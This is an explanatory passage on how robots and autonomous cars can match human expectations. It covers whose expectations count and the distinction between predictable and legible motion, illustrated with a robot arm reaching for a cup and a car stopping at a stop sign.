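Someone also has to decide whose expectations count. In a factory, a written procedure may settle this. The drivers Perry and Ammari interviewed disagreed. One liked Tesla's more aggressive setting because it seemed more human, noting that people roll through stop signs all the time. Expectations also change with experience. An owner whose car wrongly brakes under the same bridge every morning will come to expect it, so braking that matches her expectations isn't necessarily correct.

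### Predictable and legible movement

A movement can also match expectations in two different ways, as Dragan and colleagues pointed out in 2013. It is predictable if an observer who knows the goal would expect it, and legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can quickly work it out from the movement.

A robot arm is reaching for the right-hand cup of two that stand 20 centimetres apart and 60 centimetres in front of it. If you know which cup it is reaching for, you expect the hand to go straight there. But a quarter of the way along that path, the hand is only 2.5 centimetres to the right of centre, and you could easily think it was heading for the other cup. If the hand first swings out to the right, so that it is 6 centimetres from centre a quarter of the way there and 12 centimetres halfway, you can tell much sooner. This path is less than 2 centimetres longer, but it would look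 odd to someone who had already asked for the right-hand cup.

If an autonomous car makes a full stop at a stop sign, a driver behind who expects it to roll through may be surprised and run into it. Copying the human habit of rolling through would avoid that surprise but put pedestrians at more risk. The car could instead make a full stop but start braking earlier than a person would, so that the driver behind can see it is going to stop. Its passengers may find this slow.
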